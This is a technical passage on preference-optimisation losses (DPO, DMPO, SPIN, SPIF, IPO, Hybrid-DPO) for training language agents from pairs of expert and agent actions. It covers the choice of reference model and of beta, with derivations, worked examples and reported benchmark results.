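The log-probability of an action is a sum over its tokens, so any tokens before the first difference between two actions contribute equally to both and cancel in the DPO loss. If two calls to a return tool differ only in the item number, the tool name and order number cancel, and training acts on the item number and whatever follows it. Behaviour cloning also trains the shared tokens, which is why it can raise the probability of the wrong call along with that of the right one.

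### Why whole trajectories need a different loss

The constant $Z(s)$ cancels because both actions are taken in the same state. Two trajectories for the same task share their first state but soon pass through different ones. Applying the single-step formula at every turn therefore gives the expert's trajectory different $\log Z(s_t)$ terms from the agent's. Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* that these terms no longer cancel, so the justification for the DPO loss does not hold for methods such as ETO that apply it to whole trajectories.

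Their alternative, DMPO, applies the KL penalty to occupancy measures rather than to the action probabilities at each state. A policy's occupancy measure is the share of its time that it spends in each combination of state and action, with later steps discounted by a factor $\gamma$. This is a single distribution over all combinations, so its normalising constant $Z$ doesn't depend on the state.

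One obstacle remains. A longer trajectory contains more copies of $\log Z$, so the terms still don't cancel when the two lengths differ. DMPO therefore divides each trajectory's total reward by the sum of its discounts, which leaves exactly one $\log Z$ on each side. The occupancy measures also contain the environment's own transition probabilities, which nobody knows, but these are the same for the policy and the reference model and disappear from the ratio. The resulting loss is

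$$L_{\text{DMPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\sum_{t=0}^{T_E-1}\beta\,\phi(t,T_E)\,\ell_t^E - \sum_{t=0}^{T_A-1}\beta\,\phi(t,T_A)\,\ell_t^A\right)\right], \qquad \phi(t,T) = \frac{1-\gamma^{T-t}}{1-\gamma^{T}}$$

where $\ell_t$ is $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for the action at step $t$, and $T_E$ and $T_A$ are the lengths of the expert's and the agent's trajectories. The weight $\phi$ favours early steps. In a trajectory of ten steps with $\gamma = 0.9$, the first action has a weight of 1, the sixth 0.63 and the last 0.15. As $\gamma$ approaches zero, only the first action counts, and DMPO becomes ordinary DPO on that action.

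Shi and colleagues expect the occupancy penalty to reduce the drift that affects cloned agents, since it favours actions that lead back to familiar states. This argument comes from imitation learning, where the target is the expert's occupancy measure. DMPO penalises distance from the reference model's occupancy measure instead, so the agent should return to good states only if the reference model visits them. Shi and colleagues also describe the loss as an approximation, because an agent's state contains its whole history. This limits how the agent can divide its time between states, so the ideal solution may be impossible to reach.

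Single-step pairs, as in StepAgent and Agentic-DPO, avoid the problem.

### When the label records only who acted

The Bradley–Terry model connects human raters' preferences to a reward, but in expert–agent pairs the expert's action always counts as preferred, whatever its quality. We can still work out which policy gives the lowest loss from how often each of two actions is labelled as the expert's.

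Let $\pi_E$ be the expert's policy and $\mu$ the distribution from which the developer samples the agent's actions. At state $s$, the expert takes action $a$ while the agent takes $b$ with probability $\pi_E(a)\,\mu(b)$. The reverse happens with probability $\pi_E(b)\,\mu(a)$. Among all pairs that contain $a$ and $b$, the share in which $a$ is the expert's is

$$\frac{\pi_E(a)\,\mu(b)}{\pi_E(a)\,\mu(b)+\pi_E(b)\,\mu(a)} = \sigma\left(\log\frac{\pi_E(a)}{\mu(a)} - \log\frac{\pi_E(b)}{\mu(b)}\right)$$

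This has exactly the Bradley–Terry form, with $\log(\pi_E/\mu)$ as the reward. Under this label, an action's reward is higher the more often the expert takes it relative to the agent.

Suppose the only possible actions are a return and an exchange. The expert chooses the return 90% of the time and the exchange 10%, while the agent chooses the return 25% of the time and the exchange 75%. In 67.5% of pairs, the expert chooses the return and the agent chooses the exchange. The reverse happens in 2.5%. In the other 30%, both choose the same action, so those pairs have no effect. The return is therefore the preferred action in about 96% of the pairs where the actions differ.

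The logistic loss is lowest when the predicted share equals the true one. That requires the implicit reward to equal $\log(\pi_E/\mu)$, up to an amount that depends only on the state. Solving for the policy gives the ideal result of one round:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid s) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\left(\frac{\pi_E(a\mid s)}{\mu(a\mid s)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

In SPIN, the model from the previous round generates the rejected responses and serves as the reference, so $\mu = \pi_{\text{ref}}$. The formula then matches the theorem that Chen and colleagues prove for SPIN with the logistic loss. If beta is also 1, the reference cancels and the new policy equals the expert. In the example, the probability of the return rises from 25% to exactly 90% in one round. A beta below 1 overshoots the expert. For example, a beta of 0.1 would raise the ratio to the tenth power and make the return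 almost certain. A beta above 1 moves the policy only part of the way to the expert.

Chen and colleagues also prove that if an agent already matches the expert, no other policy has a lower loss. Their proof gives the lowest possible loss as $\log 2$ minus a Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the KL divergence that is zero for identical distributions and at most $\log 2$. Here it compares the distribution of pairs with the same distribution after the expert's and agent's actions are swapped. If the loss on fresh pairs stays close to $\log 2$ (about 0.693) however long training runs, the agent's actions may have become impossible to tell from the expert's. A very low loss means they are still easy to tell apart.

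At beta 1, the target is the same as in behaviour cloning. If training on pairs does better than cloning, the advantage must come from how it approaches the target with limited data and an imperfect model, or from a beta that makes the target sharper than the expert's own distribution of actions. Sharpening can help. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, note that cloning tends to cover everything the expert does, and that concentrating on part of it is sometimes preferable.

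The formula also shows when training penalises a good action. If the expert and the agent both check the order first half the time and the profile first half the time, each lookup is preferred as often as it is rejected, so the probabilities don't change. An agent that checks the profile first 90% of the time moves towards the expert's even split, which is harmless but useless. The damage is greatest for an action that the expert never takes, because its ideal probability is zero even if it is better than anything in the recordings. Chen and colleagues accept that SPIN has this limitation, since the model can only become as good as a fixed set of demonstrations allows.

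Agentic-DPO changes the target by drawing four samples from the agent when choosing the rejected action. Removing samples that match the expert's action makes no difference by itself. In the two-action example, four samples include at least one exchange 99.6% of the time and at least one return 68% of the time. When the expert chooses the exchange, the return is therefore available as the rejected action far more often than with one sample. At beta 1, the ideal policy chooses the return 81% of the time instead of 90%. The target changes only where the expert's choices vary. If the expert always chooses the return, both sampling schemes lead to a policy that always chooses it.

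These results assume that the trainer sees many expert actions at each state and finds the best possible policy. An agent's recordings rarely contain the same state twice, because each state includes a whole conversation, so the data usually contain only one expert action per state. That action wins every comparison, so a larger margin always lowers the loss. Similar states share the model's parameters and training stops, which together keep the agent from becoming certain of every recorded action. The formula is therefore best read as the direction in which training pushes the policy.

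### The same loss as a contest

*Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, February 2026) connected SPIN to adversarial imitation learning, an older family of methods. These methods have two players. One chooses a reward that scores the expert's actions above the agent's, and the other chooses a policy that earns as much of this reward as possible. If no reward can distinguish the agent's actions from the expert's, the agent has matched the expert. In SPIN, one network fills both roles, because the implicit reward is a function of the policy.

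Let $t$ be the gap between the expert's average reward and the agent's. The variants differ in how the loss depends on $t$ and in what limits the size of the reward. Together, these two choices determine which distance between agent and expert training reduces.

| Variant | Function of the gap $t$ to maximise | Limit on the reward | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN with a linear loss | $t$ | A cap that training does not enforce | Total variation |
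| SPIN with the usual logistic loss | $-\log(1+e^{-t})$ | A cap that training does not enforce | KL divergence |
| SPIF, the method of Li and colleagues | $t$ | A penalty on the squared reward | Mixed chi-squared |

Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between the expert's and the agent's probabilities. The mixed chi-squared distance compares the expert's probabilities with the average of the expert's and the agent's. It squares each difference, divides it by the corresponding average, and sums the results.

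SPIN's own proof shows that the lowest loss in a single round of ordinary SPIN depends on a Jensen–Shannon divergence. Li and colleagues justify the KL label in its entry by what happens over several rounds. Starting from SPIN's one-round solution, they prove that the KL divergence from expert to agent shrinks by a factor of at least $1 - 1/\beta$ each round. The proof requires a beta of at least 1. The original SPIN runs used 0.1 until the last iteration, when Chen and colleagues raised it to 5.0, so the result covers only that iteration.

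Li and colleagues are mainly concerned that the reward has no limit. The implicit reward is beta times a log-ratio, and it falls without bound as the policy drives an action's probability to zero. This is most harmful when the expert's response is no better than the model's, because training can then produce an extreme reward from a meaningless comparison. They also prove that the contest approaches an equilibrium at a rate proportional to $R_{\max}^2/\sqrt{K}$, where $K$ is the number of rounds and $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. If the reward has no limit, $R_{\max}$ is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. Even with a limit, the bound applies only to the linear loss and to the average of the policies from all rounds, whereas developers use the last policy.

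SPIF adds a penalty on the squared reward, with strength $c$. The best reward for separating the expert from the agent then becomes

$$r^*(s,a) = \frac{1}{c}\cdot\frac{\pi_E(a\mid s) - \pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_E(a\mid s) + \pi(a\mid s)}$$

which always lies between $-1/c$ and $1/c$. In practice, SPIF trains the implicit reward of each expert response towards $1/c$ and that of each model response towards $-1/c$, using squared errors. A further term penalises large changes from the previous round. The logistic loss always improves with a larger margin, but a squared error grows again once the reward passes its target.

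Li and colleagues tested SPIF against SFT, SPIN and another SPIN variant called SPACE, using 50,000 chat examples and three models. The table shows the average score on four benchmarks of knowledge and common sense after three rounds. The last row shows accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

| Model | SFT | SPIN | SPACE | SPIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 64.9 | 64.8 | 65.7 | 66.7 |
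| Mistral-7B | 64.3 | 64.5 | 64.8 | 65.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 73.3 | 73.4 | 73.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen3-4B on GSM8K | 85.7 | 86.3 | 87.2 | 88.6 |

SPIF had the highest four-benchmark average for every model, but its lead over SFT was less than 2 points. SPIN's averages were almost the same as SFT's. None of the benchmarks involves an agent acting over several turns.

It is less clear that the bounded reward caused the gains. Li and colleagues show that SPIF's rewards stay much smaller than SPIN's, and that its gradients stay between about 10 and 100, while SPIN's start near 10,000 and fall to about 0.0001. But they ran SPIF with a beta of 0.001 and SPIN with its recommended settings, which included a beta of 0.1 in the original work. The implicit reward is proportional to beta, so the same change in the policy would give a reward 100 times smaller under SPIF. Beta also scales the gradient, and with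 $c = 2$, as in their runs, it is the only difference between the two methods' gradients at the start of a round. The different betas could therefore explain most of the initial difference in gradient size, though not the later fall in SPIN's gradients.

The low beta also makes the bound very loose in terms of probability. At a beta of 0.001, a target reward of 0.5 corresponds to a log-ratio of 500, which most responses of at most 256 tokens probably cannot reach. Still, setting $c$ to 0.5 or 8 gave worse results than setting it to 2. A comparison at equal beta would show more directly whether the squared error helps.

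### StepAgent's separate discriminator

StepAgent's second variant, StepAgent-Inverse, gives the two parts of the contest to two networks. A discriminator $D$ learns to tell the expert's actions from the agent's, and its output serves as a reward for PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. The design follows GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning), an earlier method from the same family. Deng and colleagues choose the discriminator that maximises

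$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log D(s,a)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_E}\left[\log(1-D(s,a))\right]$$

At a given state, the best discriminator is $D = \pi_\theta/(\pi_\theta+\pi_E)$, which is close to 1 for actions typical of the agent, so $\log\frac{1-D}{D} = \log\frac{\pi_E}{\pi_\theta}$. The DPO loss fits the same log-ratio through the implicit reward when the agent's actions come from the current policy. The two variants therefore learn the same comparison, but the discriminator variant needs an extra network.

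The published algorithm appears to contain a sign error. It gives PPO the reward $\log D$, which is highest for the actions most typical of the agent. In Zeng and colleagues' description of GAIL, the policy minimises $\log D$. StepAgent-Inverse improved on SFT in every test, so the code presumably uses the correct sign.

Across seven datasets of web tasks, simulated environments and question answering, the two variants scored almost the same. With Llama 3 8B, the DPO variant averaged 55.1 and the discriminator variant 55.4, compared with 49.5 for SFT. With Mistral 7B, the averages were 51.3, 51.4 and 45.3 respectively. Deng and colleagues attribute the discriminator variant's small lead to its explicit reward, which provides a clearer objective. But the two variants never differed by more than 0.7 points on any dataset, which is one task on ALFWorld's 134-task test set. The discriminator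 variant also did worse in five of the six question answering comparisons, so these results give little reason to train a second network.

### How far the convergence proof reaches

Deng and colleagues also try to prove, for both variants, that the agent's occupancy measure comes close to the expert's after enough rounds. They assume the losses are bounded and cannot change abruptly, and conclude that gradient descent reaches a local minimum. They then argue that minimising either loss amounts to minimising a KL or Jensen–Shannon divergence between the agent and the expert.

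The DPO loss does not satisfy the first assumption, because it grows without limit as the margin becomes more negative. Even if it did, a local minimum would not be enough, because the one-round solution describes the global minimum and the loss of a large neural network may have many local minima.

For the DPO variant, the second step repeats the derivation from a reward and the Bradley–Terry model, and ends with the claim that the result is equivalent to minimising the KL divergence. But the KL divergence in that derivation is between the policy and the reference model, and does not involve the expert. The argument would be the same if the preferred actions came from human raters. SPIN's theorem provides the link to the expert, because it relies on one action in each pair coming from the expert and the other from the model.

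That link covers only the choice of action at a given state. An occupancy measure also depends on which states the agent reaches, but StepAgent samples the agent's actions only at states from the expert's recordings. The discriminator therefore compares the two policies' actions only at the expert's states, whereas GAIL's result concerns the states each policy reaches by itself.

A perfect match would close this gap. If the agent chose actions with the same probabilities as the expert at every state the expert can reach, both would start from the same first message, reach the same second states equally often, and so on to the end of the task. An approximate match does not guarantee this, because small errors can still accumulate from step to step, as they do in behaviour cloning.

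## Choosing the reference model

The DPO loss measures changes in the policy relative to a second model, called the reference. Developers usually use a frozen copy of the policy from just before preference training. Using a different reference changes which pairs influence training most and for how long.

### What the reference does in the loss

Let the gap $g$ be the log-probability of the expert action minus that of the agent action under a single model. The margin is then the policy's gap minus the reference's gap, and each pair acts on the policy with weight $w$:

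$$h = g_\theta - g_{\text{ref}}, \qquad w = \sigma(-\beta h)$$

If the policy starts as a copy of the reference, every margin is zero and every pair has a weight of 0.5. Without subtracting the reference's log-probabilities, the weights would differ between pairs from the start. In Mei Davis's case, the model gives the return call a probability of 0.2 and the exchange call 0.6, so at a beta of 1 the weight would be 0.75. With the two probabilities swapped, it would be 0.25. Chen and Yuille show that if the policy starts as a copy of the reference and the agent actions are plain samples from it, the first DPO update changes the model's scores for the possible actions in the same direction as behaviour cloning, scaled by $\beta/2$.

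The reference model determines when a pair counts as learned. A pair's weight in the gradient falls as the policy's log-probability gap between the expert and agent actions rises above the reference's gap, even if the agent action is still more likely.

*Pre-DPO* (2025) calls the reference a "data weight adjuster". It trains a model on the pairs, makes the result the reference, and then trains the original model again from the beginning. The margins no longer start at zero, because the reference now differs from the starting model. Suppose the original model has a log-probability gap of 0 between the expert and agent actions on some pair, and the first run raised it to 3. The margin at the start of the second run is −3, which gives a weight of 0.95 at a beta of 1. A pair whose gap the first run left unchanged starts with a weight of 0.5. The second run therefore gives more weight to the pairs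 that the first run learned.

### Why the reference is a poor leash

The DPO loss contains only the two actions in each pair, whereas the KL penalty in its derivation averages over everything the policy might do. People often describe the reference as keeping the whole policy close to its starting point, which fits the penalty better than the loss.

In Mei Davis's case, a policy that gives the return and exchange calls probabilities of 0.4 and 0.3 has the same loss as one that gives them 0.1 and 0.075. If all other outputs keep their relative probabilities, the KL divergence to the reference is 0.19 from the first policy and 0.94 from the second. If the second policy instead put its remaining probability of 0.825 on a single reply that has a one-in-a-million probability under the reference, the divergence would be 11.0, with no change in the loss.

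In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) prove that the divergence can even be infinite. Their example has three possible responses, and the reference gives the third a probability of zero. DPO learns almost the right implicit reward for the first two but gives each slightly too little probability, and the remainder goes to the third. A language model gives every text some probability, so the divergence stays finite in practice, but the loss does not usefully limit it.

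They also measured the effect on summarising Reddit posts. Their remedy is to sample responses from the policy during training and add an explicit KL penalty on them. Compared with DPO alone, the penalty reduced divergence from the reference, from 44.9 to 27.1 for a 1.4-billion-parameter model and from 69.0 to 49.0 for a 2.8-billion-parameter model. It also raised the share of summaries that GPT-4 chose over the comparison summaries, from 42.2% to 46.4% for the smaller model and from 44.4% to 50.5% for the larger one. The extra samples need no scores, so a developer could use the same penalty with expert–agent pairs and remain reward-free. However, sampling throughout training takes extra time.

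*C2-DPO* (2025) proposes a constraint that needs less compute. It ties the combined probability of the two responses to their combined probability under the reference model. If the constraint applies to the plain sum, the probabilities of the return and exchange calls must still total 0.8, which rules out the policy that gave them 0.1 and 0.075.

The reference also does little to restrain individual tokens. In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) compared DPO-trained chat models with their references and found that the probabilities of a small set of tokens had changed far more than the rest. Among common tokens, the end-of-response token had lost the most probability, so the models wrote longer answers.

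### The base model or the warmed-up checkpoint

The simplest reference is the base model, before it has seen any expert recordings. Rafailov and colleagues recommend the fine-tuned model that produced the compared responses. If that model is unavailable, they fine-tune a model on the preferred responses to bring the reference closer to the source of the data. With expert–agent pairs, the preferred responses are the expert actions, so this fine-tuning is a warm-up by behaviour cloning.

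If the base model is the reference for a warmed-up policy, the margin already includes the progress made by cloning. Suppose cloning has moved the log-probability gap between the expert and agent actions in a pair from −5 to −1. With the base model as reference, the margin starts at 4, and the pair's gradient weight at a beta of 1 is only 0.02. With the warmed-up checkpoint as reference, the margin starts at 0 and the weight at 0.5.

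Warm-up also gives the expert's actions a reasonable probability under the reference. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) points out that the implicit reward is undefined for an output with zero probability under the reference and unreliable when that probability is very small. If the reference gives an expert action a log-probability of −30 and training raises it to −20, the margin grows by 10 even if the agent action's probability stays the same. At a beta of 1, the loss on the pair is then close to zero, although the policy would take the expert action only about twice in a billion attempts.

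In *Agent Q*, Putta, Mills and colleagues (2024) trained web agents with DPO on pairs from a search over possible actions. The original Llama 3 70B model completed only 18.6% of bookings on the restaurant site OpenTable, so they first fine-tuned it on 600 successful trajectories. This raised the rate to 67.2%, and they used the fine-tuned model as the reference for DPO. The full method then reached 81.7% without search at test time.

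Agentic-DPO uses the warmed-up checkpoint as both its starting policy and its frozen reference. When Chen and Yuille removed the warm-up, accuracy on StableToolBench fell to 0.0% in every run, from 90.9% for the 2-billion-parameter Qwen model and 76.5% for the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3. They report that without warm-up, the parser rejected every output, because the agent's actions drifted away from the required format before the preference loss could help. An action that doesn't parse can't form a pair and also scores zero in the test.

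This explanation seems incomplete. The untrained Qwen model scored 45.2% on the same benchmark, so it could already write many valid calls, and something in the training must have destroyed that ability. Removing the warm-up also changed the starting policy, the source of the agent actions and the reference all at once. The experiment therefore shows that Agentic-DPO needs the warm-up, but not that the reference in particular has to be the warmed-up model.

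### A later model or a stronger one

When training runs in several rounds, the model from the previous round can become the new reference, as in SPIN and Agent Q. This resets all the margins to zero and makes the reference the same model that produced the new agent actions. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that a fixed reference makes training more stable but may limit how far the model can adapt. With a moving reference, however, small changes can add up over the rounds because nothing holds the policy near its original behaviour.

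Liu and colleagues tested whether a more capable model makes a better reference. They trained two 7-billion-parameter chat models, one built on Mistral 7B and the other, called Tulu 2, on Llama 2. For training data they used UltraFeedback, a set of chat prompts with pairs of responses that GPT-4 had scored. The table shows win rates in per cent on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with GPT-4's own. The win rates are corrected for answer length and are for the best beta for each combination.

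| Reference | Mistral-based model | Tulu 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No DPO training | 7.57 | 8.50 |
| The model itself | 16.25 | 10.46 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | 20.25 | 7.85 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 15.37 | 11.17 |

Each model did best with a stronger reference from its own family. Llama 3 was much the stronger of the two outside references, scoring 34.40 against 20.55 for Mistral Instruct, but the Mistral-based model did slightly worse with it than with no outside reference. Liu and colleagues suggest that the reference has to be similar to the model in training. This is plausible, but two models are too few to establish it as a rule.

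Combining several references doesn't seem to help. *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (2025) found that training with almost any single reference beat nearly all the schemes for combining them.

A developer with access to the expert's token probabilities could use the expert as the stronger reference, but this changes the target of training. In the earlier two-action example, with the agent as reference and a beta of 1, the ideal policy matched the expert by choosing the return 90% of the time. With the expert as reference, it chooses the return 99.6% of the time, because the loss trains the policy to favour the return more strongly than the reference does, and the reference already chooses it 90% of the time.

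### Storing probabilities instead of a second model

A reference model with 9 billion parameters takes about 18 gigabytes of memory at two bytes per parameter. It needs no gradients, so it uses much less memory than the policy being trained, but a developer may still need smaller batches or more hardware to fit it.

For each pair, the loss needs only the reference model's log-probabilities for the expert action and the agent action. In Agent Q, Putta and colleagues store each action with its probability when the model generates it, then read the stored values during training, so no second model has to be in memory.

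Expert–agent pairs need one extra step to get the expert action's log-probability, because the model didn't generate that action. The developer can run the warmed-up model over all the expert actions once before training. Agentic-DPO's StableToolBench data has 3,786 expert actions, each paired with one agent action, so this means storing 7,572 log-probabilities. Writing every pair in four templates raises the total to 30,288, still a tiny file. Rewritten histories and fresh agent actions each need new values.

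The stored probabilities must come from the same calculation that the trainer uses. If the sampling software reports probabilities after adjusting them for temperature (a setting that makes outputs more or less varied), the margins won't start at zero. If the store keeps actions from several rounds with their original probabilities, the trainer compares each pair with the model that generated its agent action, so training uses several reference models at once.

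### Training without a reference

Some methods remove the reference from the loss entirely. Raheja and Pochhi describe two of the best known, SimPO and ORPO. SimPO uses the average log-probability per token:

$$L_{\text{SimPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|a^E|}\log\pi_\theta(a^E\mid s) - \frac{\beta}{|a^A|}\log\pi_\theta(a^A\mid s) - \gamma\right)\right]$$

Here $|a|$ is the number of tokens in an action, and $\gamma$ is a positive target for the expert action's lead. ORPO adds to the SFT loss a term that compares the odds of the two actions, where an event with probability $p$ has odds $p/(1-p)$. The SFT part keeps raising the probability of the expert action, so ORPO needs neither a reference nor a separate warm-up stage. T-SPIN, a later variant of SPIN, also needs no reference.

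Liu and colleagues tested removing the reference model without replacing it. Their Mistral-based model scored 12.84 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 16.25 for DPO, and its average answer grew from 359 to 745 tokens. ORPO scored 14.7 in a comparable setting.

SimPO has done better in other tests. In *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a fine-tuned Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback. It scored 30.7 with SimPO and 24.3 with DPO. A Mistral model scored 27.3 with SimPO and 22.6 with DPO. Training therefore doesn't need a reference model if something else, such as SimPO's length correction and target lead, stabilises it.

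None of these comparisons used agents. Averaging log-probability over tokens may work less well for tool calls than for chat, because two calls can differ in a single item number. If two 40-token calls differ by 4 in log-probability, their averages differ by only 0.1. SimPO uses a larger beta to compensate, and Yuan and colleagues tried values of 2 and 10. But the same beta has to work for both long replies and short calls, where one wrong argument is a large part of the text.

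### When the loss is satisfied too early

Yuan and colleagues call a pair pessimistic when the reference prefers the rejected response. On these pairs, the DPO weight starts to fall as soon as the policy does better than the reference, even if the policy still prefers the rejected response. They call this premature satisfaction.

Suppose the reference's gap on a pair is −5, which makes the agent action 148 times as likely as the expert action. Training raises the policy's gap to −3, so the margin is 2. At a beta of 1, the weight falls from 0.50 to 0.12, although the agent action is still 20 times as likely as the expert action. An agent that takes its most likely action would still make the same mistake.

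The remedy, Hybrid-DPO, treats a pessimistic reference as neutral. It replaces the reference's gap in the margin with zero whenever that gap is negative:

$$h = g_\theta - \max(0,\, g_{\text{ref}})$$

Pairs where the reference already prefers the expert action are unaffected. For the example pair, the weights at a beta of 1 change as follows.

| Policy's gap | More likely action | DPO weight | Hybrid-DPO weight |
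|---|---|---|---|
| −5 (start) | Agent's, 148 times | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| −3 | Agent's, 20 times | 0.12 | 0.95 |
| 0 | Equally likely | 0.007 | 0.50 |
| 2 | Expert's, 7 times | 0.001 | 0.12 |

Hybrid-DPO gives up the equal start. Pairs that the reference gets badly wrong begin with almost twice the weight they have under DPO.

Pessimistic pairs are common even in ordinary chat data. Liu and colleagues' two starting models gave the worse response a higher probability in about 56% of UltraFeedback's validation pairs. Yuan and colleagues found that about 45% of the training pairs were still pessimistic under a reference they had trained with SimPO. A better reference therefore reduces the number of pessimistic pairs but doesn't eliminate them.

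Sampling the agent actions from the reference makes such pairs especially likely, because a model tends to produce actions that it gives a high probability. Agentic-DPO's filter makes them even more likely, because it favours the most probable mistakes and skips many states where the gap would have been positive. If the actions include written reasoning, the model will nearly always give its own wording a higher probability than the expert's.

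Yuan and colleagues tested the remedy by itself by training the same fine-tuned Llama 3 model with DPO and with Hybrid-DPO, using identical settings and the starting model as reference. With Hybrid-DPO, the better response was the more probable one in 60.4% of validation pairs, compared with 55.9% for DPO. The AlpacaEval 2 score was 28.8, compared with 24.3 for DPO, and GPT-4 rated the Hybrid-DPO model's answers better in 55.9% of direct comparisons. Training took about 7 hours with either method.

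Their main result, an average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO, comes from a version that also uses a SimPO-trained model as the reference and requires the preferred response to lead by an extra fixed amount. With the same Llama 3 model, this version scored 34.7, compared with 29.3 without the SimPO reference, so that reference contributed at least as much as the remedy itself. Ordinary DPO might also have gained from it, as it did in Liu and colleagues' experiments.

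Premature satisfaction is a greater risk for agents that write long reasoning or train with a high beta. Yuan and colleagues used a beta of 0.01 in the direct comparison. At that value, the weight in the example falls only from 0.500 to 0.495, and Hybrid-DPO would make it 0.507. Chat responses run to hundreds of tokens, so their gaps can be large enough to matter even at a low beta. The gaps for short tool calls are usually too small, and Agentic-DPO uses an even lower beta of 0.008.

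Ordering more pairs correctly also doesn't guarantee better output. When Liu and colleagues removed the reference model, the trained model ordered 69.7% of validation pairs correctly, compared with 60.5% for DPO, but its answers were worse. In chat, a model will almost never write either response in a pair word for word, so how it orders them is a poor guide to what it will write. The order probably matters more for a short tool call, which an agent may well reproduce exactly.

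Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their remedy can make wrong labels more harmful. If the reference prefers the rejected response because that response really is better, DPO soon reduces the pair's weight, whereas Hybrid-DPO keeps training the model to prefer the worse response. Expert–agent pairs carry this risk whenever the agent has found an equally good action, as the model did with many formulas in the spreadsheet experiments. Such a pair is likely to be pessimistic, because the model tends to favour its own answer when it is as good as the expert's, and Hybrid-DPO would give the pair close to the maximum weight.

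## Choosing beta

Beta multiplies the margin inside the DPO loss. In the derivation, it sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model, so a smaller beta lets the ideal policy move further, as developers usually expect. In an actual run, beta also changes the size of each update, and its effect depends on the optimiser and on how often training repeats the same pairs.

### What beta does to the ideal policy

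Suppose a customer wants a refund that the shop's rules may not allow. The agent can look up the order, ask for more details, or transfer the customer to a human. Suppose the trainer sees many expert actions at this state and samples the agent actions from the reference model. As derived earlier, the ideal policy after one round gives each action its reference probability times $(\pi_E/\pi_{\text{ref}})^{1/\beta}$, rescaled so the probabilities sum to 1. The results below use invented probabilities for the reference model and the expert.

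| Policy | Look up the order | Ask for details | Transfer to a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Expert | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Ideal, beta 2 | 0.877 | 0.101 | 0.023 |
| Ideal, beta 1 | 0.850 | 0.100 | 0.050 |
| Ideal, beta 0.5 | 0.699 | 0.086 | 0.215 |
| Ideal, beta 0.1 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | above 0.999 |

As in the two-action example, a beta below 1 overshoots the expert. With three actions, the policy overshoots towards the one that the expert takes most often *relative to the agent*. The expert transfers customers five times as often as the agent does, and looks up the order slightly less often. Once beta falls below about 0.37, the transfer becomes the most likely action. At a beta of 0.1, the exponent turns the ratio of 5 into almost 10 million, so the ideal agent would transfer practically every such customer, although the expert transfers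 one in 20.

In pairs that contain a transfer and a lookup, the transfer is the expert's action 84% of the time. For the model to predict that share, beta times the margin has to equal 1.66. The margin has to be 1.66 at a beta of 1 but 16.6 at a beta of 0.1, which means changing the ratio of the two actions' probabilities by a factor of about 15 million.

Sharpening of this kind helps if the rare action is a skill the agent lacks, but does harm if the action is rare for a good reason. The table shows the policies with the lowest possible loss, but real runs at a low beta stop far short of them. Training ends after a limited number of updates, and a model that has to handle thousands of other states can't easily change one ratio by a factor of 15 million. SPIN, for instance, used a beta of 0.1 in most of its rounds, and its model still improved.

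### When the expert action always wins

Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, argue that when one action wins every comparison with another, beta has no influence on where training is heading. This seems to contradict the table. The Bradley–Terry model can assign a probability of 100% only if the difference in reward is infinite. The best margin is then infinite too, and the losing action's ideal probability is zero whatever the value of beta, even though beta is supposed to keep the policy near the reference. The problem also arises when the true preference is weaker. If raters would choose an action 80% of the time but the dataset contains only one or two comparisons, the action may well win all of them.

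The two results assume different amounts of data. In the refund example, the trainer sees the expert choose each of the three actions, so each is sometimes preferred and sometimes rejected, and a finite margin fits the labels best. Agent recordings usually hold only one expert action per state, so Azar and colleagues' argument applies to them.

Real training probably lies between these cases, because similar states share the model's parameters. While the model is still learning what refund requests have in common, a hundred similar states with one demonstration each act somewhat like one state with a hundred demonstrations, and the table is a fair guide to the direction of training. If training repeats the pairs until the model distinguishes individual conversations, the expert action is always the preferred one in its state, and the margin can grow without limit.

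Azar and colleagues' remedy, identity preference optimisation (IPO), gives the margin a finite target:

$$L_{\text{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2\right]$$

At a beta of 0.1, the target margin is 5. In Mei Davis's case, the exchange call starts three times as likely as the return call. A margin of 5 would make the return call about 49 times as likely as the exchange call, and a larger margin would increase the loss again. Beta therefore limits the margin here, even if the expert action is always preferred.

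IPO also reacts less strongly than DPO to uneven labels. If one action wins a share $p$ of its comparisons with another, the best margin for those comparisons alone is $(2p-1)/(2\beta)$. For the transfer and the lookup, with $p$ at 0.84 and beta at 0.1, the margin is 3.4. The lookup would remain three times as likely as the transfer, whereas the DPO optimum makes the transfer more than 170,000 times as likely as the lookup.

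IPO's better-behaved optimum doesn't necessarily give a better model. In *GAW-PO*, Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 209,000 pairs of chat responses and tested it on 11 benchmarks of mathematics, reasoning, coding and question answering. Its average score was 39.9 before preference training, 40.7 with IPO and 41.0 with DPO. They trained for a single pass over the data, which gives the model little chance to memorise pairs, so the comparison hardly tests the problem that IPO addresses. They also had no published IPO settings for language models to follow, and reused DPO's beta of 0.1.

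### Beta also sets the size of the updates

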